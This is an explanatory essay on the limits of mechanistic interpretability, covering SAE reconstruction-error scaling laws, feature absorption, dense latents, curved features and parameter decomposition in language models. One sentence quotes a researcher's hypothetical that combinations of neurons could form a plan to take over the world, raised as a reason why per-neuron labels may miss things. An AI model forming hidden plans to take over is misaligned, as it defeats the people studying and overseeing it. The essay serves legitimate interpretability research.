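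Smith's deeper argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something without containing any part that stands for it. A chess player might look up a mental rule about how knights move, but something still has to apply the rule, and if applying it meant consulting another rule, the chain would never end. Some machinery must therefore behave correctly without consulting a rule. Dennett called this knowledge tacit. Smith's starkest case is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. If it chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep gave A the better expected result, the program may not store the reason for its choice anywhere.

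This is a strong objection to relying on a catalogue of features, and Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident in it. But it points to a limit of that method, because tacit knowledge can still have a short description. The rules of AlphaZero's search would fit on a few pages, but the explanation of one particular move may be impossible to shorten if the only way to show that A beats B is to repeat the search. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights, and he used the example only to show that this kind of computation can exist. He still saw value in SAEs as approximate tools for exploration.

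### A candidate for structure with no short description

A network limit requires something more arbitrary than a search procedure, and superposition may supply it. When features share dimensions, the connections between them have to share weights, and this creates links between features that have nothing to do with one another. Olah and colleagues call these links interference weights. They studied them in small networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to recover them:

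x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the 100 features, W packs them into 20 dimensions, Wᵀ unpacks them, b is a constant, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The product WᵀW is a table of 10,000 connections between features. Ideally every feature would connect only to itself, so the table would have 100 ones on its diagonal and 9,900 zeros elsewhere. Twenty dimensions are too few for that, so many of the 9,900 are nonzero.

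When Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random seed, the useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference in one was unrelated to the interference in the other. A researcher could not predict the interference from the task. The shortest exact description of it may well be a copy of the network's weights, the 2,000 numbers in W.

A faithful explanation could leave out the interference if it didn't matter. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as intended, can ignore it, but they aren't fully convinced. One hypothesis is that interference helps cause adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network.

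Even if researchers can ignore the interference, they first have to separate it from the real connections. In a more realistic toy network, real and interfering connections overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones wouldn't work. Researchers could remove each connection in turn and see whether predictions got worse, but a billion features have 10¹⁸ possible connections. Olah and colleagues found that shortcuts requiring less computation were promising in toy networks. They have low confidence in their conclusions, but suggest that interference may be "the fundamental bottleneck" for global analysis. If so, a network limit and a search limit would occur together, because the interference is arbitrary and finding the orderly part underneath it takes a lot of computation.

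### Concepts foreign to people

Concepts that are exact but foreign to people, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts", would create a reader limit. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that many neurons look incoherent only because people have been looking for the wrong concepts. The newsletter Hyperdimensional illustrates the idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. The list seems random until someone notices that Italy produces everything on it.

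Cammarata's best-known real example is a neuron in an early image classifier that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as proof that networks mix concepts arbitrarily, but Cammarata concluded that it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Those extra cases matter because people can find a theme in almost any list after the fact, and a theme becomes credible when it also predicts which new items belong.

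Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, a language model. Cammarata counted each neuron's poles separately, apparently meaning the positive and negative directions in which it can respond. He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. He later re-examined that model with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

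If these figures hold up, much of what looked alien was only unfamiliar, and the reader limit is further away than sceptics assumed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought that Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of Cammarata's examples still responded to unrelated things. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI...*, he called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Even a neuron with one main function can have others that a faithful explanation would have to include.

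### Letting AI systems read the explanation

Cammarata thinks AI agents could do much of this work. This suggests another answer to the reader limit, because an explanation too long for any person might not be too long for a machine. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, already uses several AI agents to break a neuron's behaviour into separate conditions, each simple enough to be proved wrong. One agent then groups similar conditions, so that a neuron with unrelated uses gets several explanations instead of one vague label.

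Earlier feature labels were often less accurate than they first seemed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that researchers used AI systems to map the features of language models and at first got encouraging results. By 2024 and 2025, closer inspection had shown that a feature with a precise label such as "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to the label. Different teams mapping the same model also reported different results.

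A feature's label can be checked for specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the feature is active, and for sensitivity, the chance that the feature is active when the concept is present. Sensitivity is harder to measure because someone has to find all the places where the concept occurs. In 2024 Anthropic had Claude do this by rating how relevant each of four concepts was to 160,000 snippets of text. One concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare to yield enough data. For the other three, the features didn't perfectly fit their labels, and there was some evidence that several features together covered each broad topic. Because the concepts were familiar, people could check some of Claude's ratings by hand, and they found them reasonable.

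That kind of check gets harder when no person understands the concept or has read the whole explanation. An AI could read a ten-million-line explanation and answer questions about it, but people would see only its short answers, and the AI would have chosen what to leave out. Using an AI reader doesn't remove the need for compression either, since a copy of the weights still explains nothing. The explanation has to be shorter than the network, or let the AI work out something that running the network wouldn't show, such as how the network would behave on a whole class of untried inputs.

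People could still test an explanation they don't understand by checking whether the AI reader's predictions come true. Suppose a person tests a random 500 of the labels on GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons and finds no mistakes. That gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of the labels are wrong, which still allows for about 1,800 wrong labels. Random testing is also poor at catching errors that matter only in rare situations, the kind that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

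Correct labels for every neuron might not be enough to explain a network, because neurons could do something together that their separate labels don't describe. Nanda worries, according to Hindustan Times, that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Even GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has about 47 billion pairs of neurons.

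## Whether the unexplained part of feature dictionaries shrinks to zero

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a partial test of whether more effort makes explanations more faithful. Researchers can train increasingly large dictionaries on the same layer of a network and measure how much of the activations each one fails to reproduce. If this residual error approaches zero, larger dictionaries might eventually capture everything in the layer. If it levels off above zero, there is some part of the activations that SAEs can't capture just by getting larger.

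Most of the measurements date from 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic first trained SAEs with millions of latents on commercial language models.

### Fitting a curve to the error

A scaling law is a formula for how the error changes as the dictionary grows. To find one, researchers train SAEs of several widths (numbers of latents) on the same activations. They keep the number of latents active on each token fixed, because an SAE that can use more latents at once has an easier task. Then they look for a curve that passes close to the measured errors. The simplest candidate is a power law:

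error = A × n^−α

Here n is the dictionary's width, and researchers fit A and α to the measurements. If α is 0.5, a dictionary four times as wide has half the error, and one sixteen times as wide has a quarter of the error. A wide enough dictionary can bring the error as close to zero as anyone wants, but never exactly to zero.

On a graph with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line. When the measured errors bend away from the line and start to flatten, researchers add a constant:

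error = A × n^−α + e

Only the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, so the curve levels off at e. Many papers call e the "irreducible" error. Researchers infer its value from how sharply the curve of measured errors bends.

### OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 and GPT-4

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) needed a constant term for the error that remains however large the dictionary gets. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a family of models that included GPT-4. The largest had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Their TopK SAEs keep the k strongest latents on each token and set the rest to zero, which removes the penalty that made earlier SAEs underestimate the strength of features.

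Their formula for GPT-4 gives the fraction of variance unexplained for any width n and any number k of active latents:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term is the constant, since it doesn't depend on n. It is about 0.20 for 32 active latents and 0.18 for 128, so allowing more active latents lowers it very slowly. Halving it would take about 3,500 times as many, and the formula stops working long before that, because reconstruction becomes trivial when k approaches the number of dimensions in the activations. For 32 active latents and 16 million in total, the first term is about 0.10, so the constant already makes up two-thirds of the error.

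Gao and colleagues had expected no constant, because a large enough dictionary can memorise the activations. They suggested that activations contain both highly structured and less structured components, and that SAEs learn the less structured ones much more slowly.

When SAEs were trained on random Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, their error fell with width at an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 small, whose activations have a similar number of dimensions. Halving the error takes about 14 times the width at an exponent of −0.26 and about 34 million times the width at −0.04. If noise accounted for an error of 0.200 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, it would account for 0.169 in one with a million, and a researcher could easily mistake that slow decline for a constant. The experiment shows that noise could produce the bend in the curve, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's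 activations contain noise.

At a fixed number of active latents, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Scaling up a model therefore makes it harder to explain with SAEs.

### How much the error costs

Gao and colleagues also replaced activations in GPT-4 with their largest SAE's reconstructions. Measured against zero ablation, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. They thought this figure overstated the SAE's quality, because zeroing the activations at that point raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

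"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" estimates how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss from scratch, and puts it at 10% of the compute OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4. Replacing the activations at a single point in the network with the dictionary's reconstruction therefore cancelled the benefit of the other 90%. A small increase in loss can cancel that much compute because a language model makes most of its progress early in training, and later improvements are small and take a lot of compute.

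The residual error is a minimum for what remains unexplained, because an SAE's latents count as explained whether or not anyone knows what they mean. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues replaced the latents' real strengths with predictions from simple rules about which short phrases activate them. This accounted for more of the model's behaviour than a list of common word pairs would, but that is a weak baseline. The rules could express only very simple patterns, and better descriptions would presumably do better. But in GPT-4, many of the latents also responded to text with no single clear theme.

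Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). All three explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and used fewer than 300 latents per token on average. The training loss fell roughly as a power law with more compute. But this loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on how strongly the latents activate, so its steady decline over the range tested doesn't show whether the error alone would level off.

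Some of that 35% may have come from faulty training. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left only about 12 million in use. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents in their largest dictionary to 7% by changing the SAE's starting weights and adding a training objective that brings dead latents back into use. Without these measures, up to 90% of latents died in some of their runs, and the error was substantially higher. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to judge how faithfully it captured the model's computation.

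### The curve for Gemma 2

Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark studied the error itself in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used publicly available SAEs for two of Google's Gemma 2 models and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active on each token, the fitted curve for a dictionary of d latents is:

fraction of variance unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × d^−0.317

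This gives an error of 0.311 for 16,384 latents, 0.219 for about a million and, by extrapolation, 0.200 for 17 million. The first 64-fold increase in width removes about 30% of the error, and the next 16-fold increase removes only 9% of what is left. At a million latents, the constant makes up 85% of the error.

Halving the part that does shrink takes an SAE about nine times as wide. In OpenAI's experiments on the GPT-4 family, wider SAEs also needed more training tokens, growing roughly as n^0.65, where n is the width. If the same held for Gemma, an SAE nine times as wide would need about four times as many tokens and nearly 40 times the computation to train.

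OpenAI's formula gives a constant of 0.189 for GPT-4 when 60 latents are active, almost the same as the 0.186 for Gemma. The two teams used different models, layers and types of SAE, so the match may be a coincidence. Checking more models would help, because a constant that stayed the same across very different networks would more likely come from the method than from anything those networks had learned.

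Curves with quite different constants can fit the same measurements almost equally well. The table below compares the published curve with two invented ones that pass through the same points at 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents.

| Latents | Constant of 0.186 | Constant of 0.10 | No constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.261 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.219 |
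| 16.8 million | 0.200 | 0.182 | 0.174 |
| 1.07 billion | 0.190 | 0.146 | 0.123 |

In the middle of the range, the three curves differ by at most 0.01, which small irregularities in how well each SAE trained could hide. At a billion latents, the curves differ widely, and only the last one continues towards zero. Gao and colleagues found that adding a constant substantially improved their fits, so the bend is probably real, but the level at which the curve ends up is much less certain.

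Another reason not to take "irreducible" literally is that a dictionary that keeps growing can eventually memorise everything, so the true curve must at some point fall below any positive constant. But this might happen only at impossibly large sizes. A dictionary with one active latent at a time would need at least 10^300 latents to reproduce structureless data in 768 dimensions with 10% error.

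The constant also depends on the kind of SAE, its sparsity, and the text used. With the same number of latents active, TopK SAEs improved faster with width than the older kind. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because more features are present by then. They used passages of only 64 tokens, while Engels and colleagues used passages of 1,024 tokens and left out the first 200.

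For SAEs of this kind, there is a practical limit to how far larger dictionaries alone can reduce the error, whether or not there is a limit in principle. Even on the curve with no constant, reducing the error to 1% would take about 10²² latents.

### What the remaining error consists of

Engels and colleagues found that a linear formula can partly predict an SAE's error from the original activations. They fitted the formula on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Another linear formula predicted only the size of the error, ignoring its direction, and explained 70–95% of the variance in size.

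If an SAE always misses a certain direction, its error includes whatever the activation contained along that direction, and a linear formula can recover this exactly. A linear formula will do badly if the SAE instead confuses features with one another in ways that depend on which others are present. The high scores therefore suggest that these SAEs fail to learn whole groups of directions. The SAEs' reconstructions were also about 10% too short, but this does not seem to explain the scores. Correcting for it would mean adding a vector that points the same way as the activation, and the formula's predictions pointed in a noticeably different direction.

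Wider dictionaries had less linear error. The nonlinear part, which the formula couldn't predict, stayed about the same at a given sparsity in the middle layers of both Gemma models. In other layers it seemed to shrink a little, although there were fewer dictionaries to compare. The fitted curve for layer 20 levels off above the nonlinear part, so if both trends continue, some linear error will remain even in very large dictionaries.

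Engels and colleagues proposed that the error has three sources:

error = features not yet learned + dense structure + mistakes introduced by the SAE

One hypothesis is that the linear error is mostly unlearned features and dense structure, while the nonlinear error is mostly the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) own mistakes. Dense structure means anything in the activations that isn't a sum of a few directions. It could be noise or features that follow a curve instead of a straight line.

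They tested this idea on artificial activations built from features that an SAE had learned. When they added noise to these activations to imitate dense structure, the amount of noise had a correlation of 0.98 with their estimate of dense structure. When they added noise to the reconstruction to imitate the SAE's mistakes, the correlation with their estimate of those mistakes was 0.90. But the method failed on artificial activations built from random directions, even with no noise added. The split is therefore trustworthy only if a network's real features are arranged much like the ones that SAEs find.

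Rare features, such as Olah's San Francisco coffee shops, probably explain much of the part that shrinks. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries generally need to be larger to have features for rarer concepts. Rare features are a less convincing explanation of the constant. When a larger dictionary learns a feature for one coffee shop, its error should drop sharply on text about that coffee shop and stay the same elsewhere. Engels and colleagues instead found that they could predict a large SAE's error on each token by multiplying a small SAE's error on the same token by a fixed number. Larger SAEs did somewhat better overall but struggled with mostly the same contexts. A huge number of features could still be too rare for any of these dictionaries to have learned, since a small and scattered contribution to the error would hardly affect this result.

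Some of the error may also come from how an SAE computes its latent activations. It uses one quick calculation, which might give a poor combination of latents even if the dictionary contains the right directions. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries but replaced this calculation with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that builds up a combination of latents step by step. The total error fell by 3–5% and the nonlinear error hardly changed, which suggests that the quick calculation isn't the main problem. However, gradient pursuit is also approximate and might miss much better combinations, and the experiment couldn't correct mistakes in the directions themselves.

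Using information from elsewhere in the network worked slightly better. Each layer's activations are the sum of the previous layer's activations and the outputs of the components in between. The SAE reconstructions of those earlier parts predicted up to about 10% of the SAE error at layer 20. Some of what one SAE misses is therefore present in the output of another, but most of the error remained unexplained.

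When Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error, the first left 54% of its target's variance unexplained and the second left 59%. The first SAE's latents were also about five percentage points more interpretable on an automated test. These results fit the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but the gaps are smaller than one might expect if the two kinds of error came from entirely separate sources.

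### Whether SAE errors do unusual damage

In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that the residual error affects the rest of the network more than random noise does. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, he inserted SAE reconstructions into a model and found that their errors raised its loss more than random changes of the same size. He called these errors pathological.

Later work made this look less alarming. In separate studies with Jake Mendel and Daniel Lee, Stefan Heimersheim compared SAE errors with pushing an activation along the difference between two real activations, instead of in a random direction. The gap between SAE errors and the comparison then disappeared. This is likely because the network makes little use of most random directions, so a random push is unusually harmless. SAE errors seem to do about as much damage as other changes that resemble the network's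 normal activity.

That means the error isn't pathological, but it isn't harmless noise either. Engels and colleagues found something similar when they added the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back into Gemma's activations. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. If either part had been mostly noise that later layers ignore, restoring it should have made little difference.

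### Dense latents

SAEs rest on the assumption that each feature is absent from most inputs, yet trained SAEs regularly contain latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in their dictionaries for GPT-2 small and repeatedly found the same few. One was active on about 40% of tokens and became more active later in a passage. Another was active on about 35% and was more active near the beginning. A third, active on about 20%, responded most strongly to repetitive text such as lists of dates.

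Dense latents often came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the less active latent was usually uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues guessed that the pairs were a sign of faulty training, and that the less active latent cancelled out accidental activity in the other.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They found that the opposing pairs reconstruct specific directions in the activations. An SAE needs a pair of latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a latent's strength can't go below zero. When they removed the directions that the dense latents covered and trained new SAEs on what was left, far fewer dense latents appeared. Faulty training alone should have produced them again, so the cause is probably in the activations themselves.

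Sun and colleagues also identified functions for many of these latents. Some track position in the text, some mark parts of speech, some adjust how spread out the model's predictions are over possible next tokens, and others promote tokens that begin with a particular letter. At least some dense structure is therefore meaningful, and researchers can describe it. That weakens the case for treating the constant as noise but doesn't settle the matter, because SAEs learned these signals. The residual error consists of what they failed to learn, which could be a different mixture.

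An SAE limited to 60 latents per token must use some of them for signals that are present most of the time, which leaves fewer for everything else. Engels and colleagues therefore propose adding a small separate channel that carries these dense signals with no sparsity requirement. This might lower the floor on the unexplained part, but researchers would have to explain the channel's contents too, and keep it too small to copy the activations.

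## Whether the remainder comes from choosing the wrong units

A separate channel for dense signals would relax the assumption of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that each feature is absent from most inputs. SAEs also assume that each feature is a single direction and that an activation is a sum of a few of these directions. If a network's real parts don't fit this description, the floor on SAE error is a limit of the method. Researchers might then get below it by choosing other units, such as pieces of the weights or the neurons themselves.

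Badly chosen units can also cause problems that don't show up as reconstruction error. An SAE can reproduce a layer's activations perfectly and still give a false account of what the layer represents.

### Latents with holes in them

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure of this kind called feature absorption, which occurs when one feature always comes with another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so in a network that represents both the word and its first letter, the "starts with S" feature is present whenever the "short" feature is.

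Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The activation is s on the word "snake" and s + t on the word "short". The obvious dictionary has one latent that detects and adds s, and another that detects and adds t. But a second dictionary works just as well:

latent 1: strength = (amount of s − amount of t), or zero if that is negative; adds s

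latent 2: strength = amount of t; adds s + t

| Word | Strengths in the obvious dictionary | Strengths in the absorbing dictionary | Reconstruction in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| snake | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | s |
| short | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | s + t |

Both dictionaries reproduce every activation exactly. In the absorbing one, however, the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", because the other latent also represents that the word starts with S.

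The sparsity penalty is lower under this arrangement. In a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the broad feature was present on 25% of inputs and the narrow one on 5%, always together with the broad one. The average total strength is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 for the obvious dictionary and 0.25 for the absorbing one. Chanin and colleagues proved that the penalty falls steadily as absorption goes from none to complete, while the reconstruction stays perfect. The advantage is smaller if every latent's direction must have length 1, because "short" then needs a strength of √2 (about 1.41), but that is still less than the 2 needed by the obvious dictionary. Absorption also helps an SAE with a fixed number of active latents, since it frees one of them for something else.

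Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four independent features, and it recovered all four. When they made a narrow feature appear only alongside a broad one, the latent for the broad feature stopped responding wherever the narrow feature appeared, an effect called absorption. Absorption was only partial when the strength of the broad feature varied. The broad latent stayed on weakly, at 0.22, when both features had a strength of 1, and switched off when the broad feature's strength fell to 0.75. Weak absorption appeared even when the narrow feature occurred without the broad one 5% of the time.

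The same thing happens in real models. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to mark tokens that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". Instead, a latent for variants of the word "short" activated. This latent pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", but it activated about five times as strongly as the main latent usually did, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it hurt the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Ablating it no longer had a significant effect once the researchers had removed its "starts with S" component.

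Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts it because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. The models date from 2024, but the proof is about the sparsity penalty and doesn't depend on the model.

Absorption increases description length without increasing the residual error, and it may even lower that error. An accurate description of the "starts with S" latent needs a list of exceptions, although the network's own feature has none. Some seemingly patternless detail in an SAE's account of a network can therefore come from the SAE.

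### Latents that break into smaller latents

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether a large enough SAE would find the "canonical" parts of a network, meaning a unique and complete set of parts that can't be divided further.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues copied latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one for the same layer of GPT-2 small. Some latents lowered the reconstruction error, which meant they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Others raised it, because the smaller SAE already had that information and was now counting it twice. Latents that pointed in a direction unlike any in the smaller SAE mostly lowered the error. By adding these and using the others to replace the most similar latents in the smaller SAE, the researchers could move in steps from an SAE with 768 latents to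 one with 12,288, and on average both kinds of change lowered the error.

The new latents support the idea that part of the residual error consists of features not yet learned. Some of the wider dictionary's other extra latents were finer versions of an existing latent, and others resembled several existing latents at once, like the latents for coloured shapes in Lewis Smith's example.

Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first, to see whether its latents could be divided. A latent for Einstein split into pieces including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Such pieces tended to resemble latents in smaller SAEs.

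This shows that the latents can be split into smaller pieces, but not that the network builds its representation of Einstein from those pieces. The direction for Einstein might overlap with the one for "scientist" only because both make similar words more likely later in a sentence. The second SAE also has a sparsity penalty, which can distort its pieces in the same ways. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that suits the task.

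### Agreement between training runs

If a network has one correct set of parts, repeated attempts to find them should give the same parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) checks this for transcoders on a small language model by comparing runs with different random starting values. For each latent in one run, the researchers found the most similar latent in the other, then averaged the similarities. A similarity of 1 means the two latents point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

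Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, scored 0.81, and cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61. When the researchers trained both kinds to preserve the model's final predictions instead, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.35.

The language model was the same in every case, so the drop came from the training objective. Many different sets of latents can lead to the same final prediction, but fewer can also reproduce the activations of every layer in between.

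Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because absorption lowers the penalty whatever the starting values, so two runs can make the same mistake. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a range of different sets of parts may be equally faithful, with no single correct one. If so, even an explanation with no residual error would face an evidence limit, because the network's behaviour would give no reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

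### Features that curve

Some features don't fit on a straight line. The days of the week, for example, repeat, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Joshua Engels and others where a cluster of SAE latents in GPT-2 reconstructed the activations for weekday names as a cycle.

If a and b are two directions at right angles, every point on a circle of radius 1 has the form

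x = cos(θ) a + sin(θ) b

where θ is the angle around the circle. Two directions therefore describe the whole circle exactly. An SAE needs four latents to do this, because a latent's strength can't be negative, and at most angles two of them have to be active together. The sparsity penalty favours a different solution, in which many latents point at different places around the circle and only the nearest one is active. Each latent covers a short arc, much as flat tiles can cover a round pillar.

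With n latents spaced evenly around the circle, the average error is about 3.3/n² of the total, which is about 3% for ten latents and 0.03% for a hundred. So latents can represent a circle with low error. But a hundred latents are then used in place of a single angle, and a list of their labels wouldn't show that they form a circle.

Features that vary in more ways at once are much harder to tile. If a feature can vary in D independent ways, n latents leave gaps whose width shrinks as n^(−1/D), and the error shrinks roughly as the square of that:

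error ∝ n^(−2/D)

Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to a quarter when D is 1, but when D is 10, halving the error takes 32 times as many latents. On a graph of error against dictionary size, such a slow decline would be hard to tell from a constant floor. Features of this kind could therefore explain the flattening that researchers have measured, but the shape of the curve doesn't show that they do, because Gaussian noise also produces a slow decline.

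Tiling can also divert latents from rare features. Suppose a circular feature is present on 10% of tokens, and an SAE increases the number of latents covering it from 10 to 20. The average error on the circle falls from 3.2% to 0.8%, so each extra latent removes about 0.00024 units of error per token. A new latent for a coffee shop that comes up once in a million tokens would remove about 0.000001 units, if the shop's feature is equally strong. Training would favour the extra tiles because each reduces the error about 240 times as much.

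One response is to look for small groups of directions instead of single ones. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, discusses a method that finds such groups without researchers specifying what to look for. In an image model, the feature for a rabbit takes up a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. In an animation of a walking wolf, the activity in one such group of dimensions moves in step with the animal. One group then replaces many single directions that each cover part of a feature. Researchers still have to work out how later layers use a position within the group. They also have to keep the groups small, since a group as large as the layer would reproduce all of its activity without explaining it.

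### Splitting the weights

SAEs and transcoders both start from activations, which are the results of a network's computation. Parameter decomposition instead tries to split up the weights that perform the computation.

A layer's weights form a matrix, or table of numbers. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a matrix connecting 768 activations to 3,072 neurons contains about 2.4 million weights. They split each matrix into a sum of much simpler components, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. A component of this matrix takes only 3,072 + 768 = 3,840 numbers to specify. It responds to one direction in the activations and adds one direction to the output. A leftover matrix makes up any difference between the sum of the components and the original matrix, and training keeps it small.

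On each token, only a few components should matter. A second neural network learns to give each component an importance g from 0 to 1. To check these values, the researchers multiply each component by a number m from g to 1 and run the model. A component with an importance of 1 therefore stays unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can be partly or fully removed. Training rewards low importance values and predictions that stay close to the original model's.

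The model has to keep working under every such combination, not just when all the unimportant components are removed. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score of a word and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so each could seem irrelevant, but removing only one shifts the score by 3. Without this requirement, someone could also cheat by inventing a separate component for each training example, built to give the right output there. These components would match the model on all the training data, but they would only be a lookup table and wouldn't explain how the model works. This method fails if components made for other examples can be switched on at any time.

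Two earlier methods, both from 2025, worked mainly on toy models. The later one, stochastic parameter decomposition, picked the combinations at random. Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adversarial parameter decomposition because it also searches for the combinations that do the most damage. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and split 24 of its matrices into 38,912 components.

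Most of those components were unnecessary. Only about 10,000 had an average importance above a very low threshold, and the model needed about 205 of them per token. The researchers then repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many components. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 components were active at least once in a million tokens, which is a stricter criterion than the importance threshold. Transcoders on the same model used nearly all their latents, however many they had.

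A stable count is what one would hope to see if the network had a definite number of parts. A second comparison is less convincing. Of the latents in a transcoder with about 4,000, 57% had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000, which suggests that they had split. For parameter components, the figure was 2.7%. But a component with no match at all also counts as unsplit, and parameter components match poorly between runs anyway. Between runs with different starting values, their output directions had an average similarity of 0.48, just under the 0.5 that counted as a match. (The researchers report similar results for cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7.)

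For whole components, the similarity between runs was only 0.28, though this is still well above the 0.01 for untrained components. Whole components score lower because their similarity is the product of two similarities, one for the direction a component reads and one for the direction it writes. The rough number of components is therefore much more consistent between runs than the components themselves.

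### What the components leave out

Changing the units didn't remove the remainder. The table gives the model's prediction error when the leftover matrix is removed and different sets of components are working. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that would train a model to the same error.

| Components in use | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
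| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The row that recovers 12% is closest to an explanation in the usual sense, because it uses only the roughly 205 components the method picks out on each token. OpenAI's largest SAE recovered 10% when it replaced the activations at a single point in GPT-4. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced computation throughout their model, which is harder, but their model was far smaller. They also warn that the comparison assumes the two models were trained with similar efficiency.

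Parameter components did have one clear advantage over transcoders in that their performance varied less between set-ups. The researchers replaced the model's neuron layers with transcoders trained to preserve its final predictions. In one set-up, each transcoder received the original model's activations. In another, it received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The best transcoders trained for the first set-up raised the loss by only 0.18 there, but transcoders trained that way raised it by about 3 in the second. Those trained for the second set-up also did badly in the first, because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying what each layer does. The parameter components raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every set-up.

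The transcoders had higher output fidelity in the set-up they were trained for, but the parameter components were probably closer to the model's actual steps. Anyone choosing between them by their best scores would have picked the transcoders.

A component can also span several of the units that researchers usually study, such as attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. In the second layer of this model, one head mostly attends to the previous token, so researchers would normally attribute this behaviour to that head. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a single pair of components produces it in several heads. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head with a moderate or strong tendency to attend to them.

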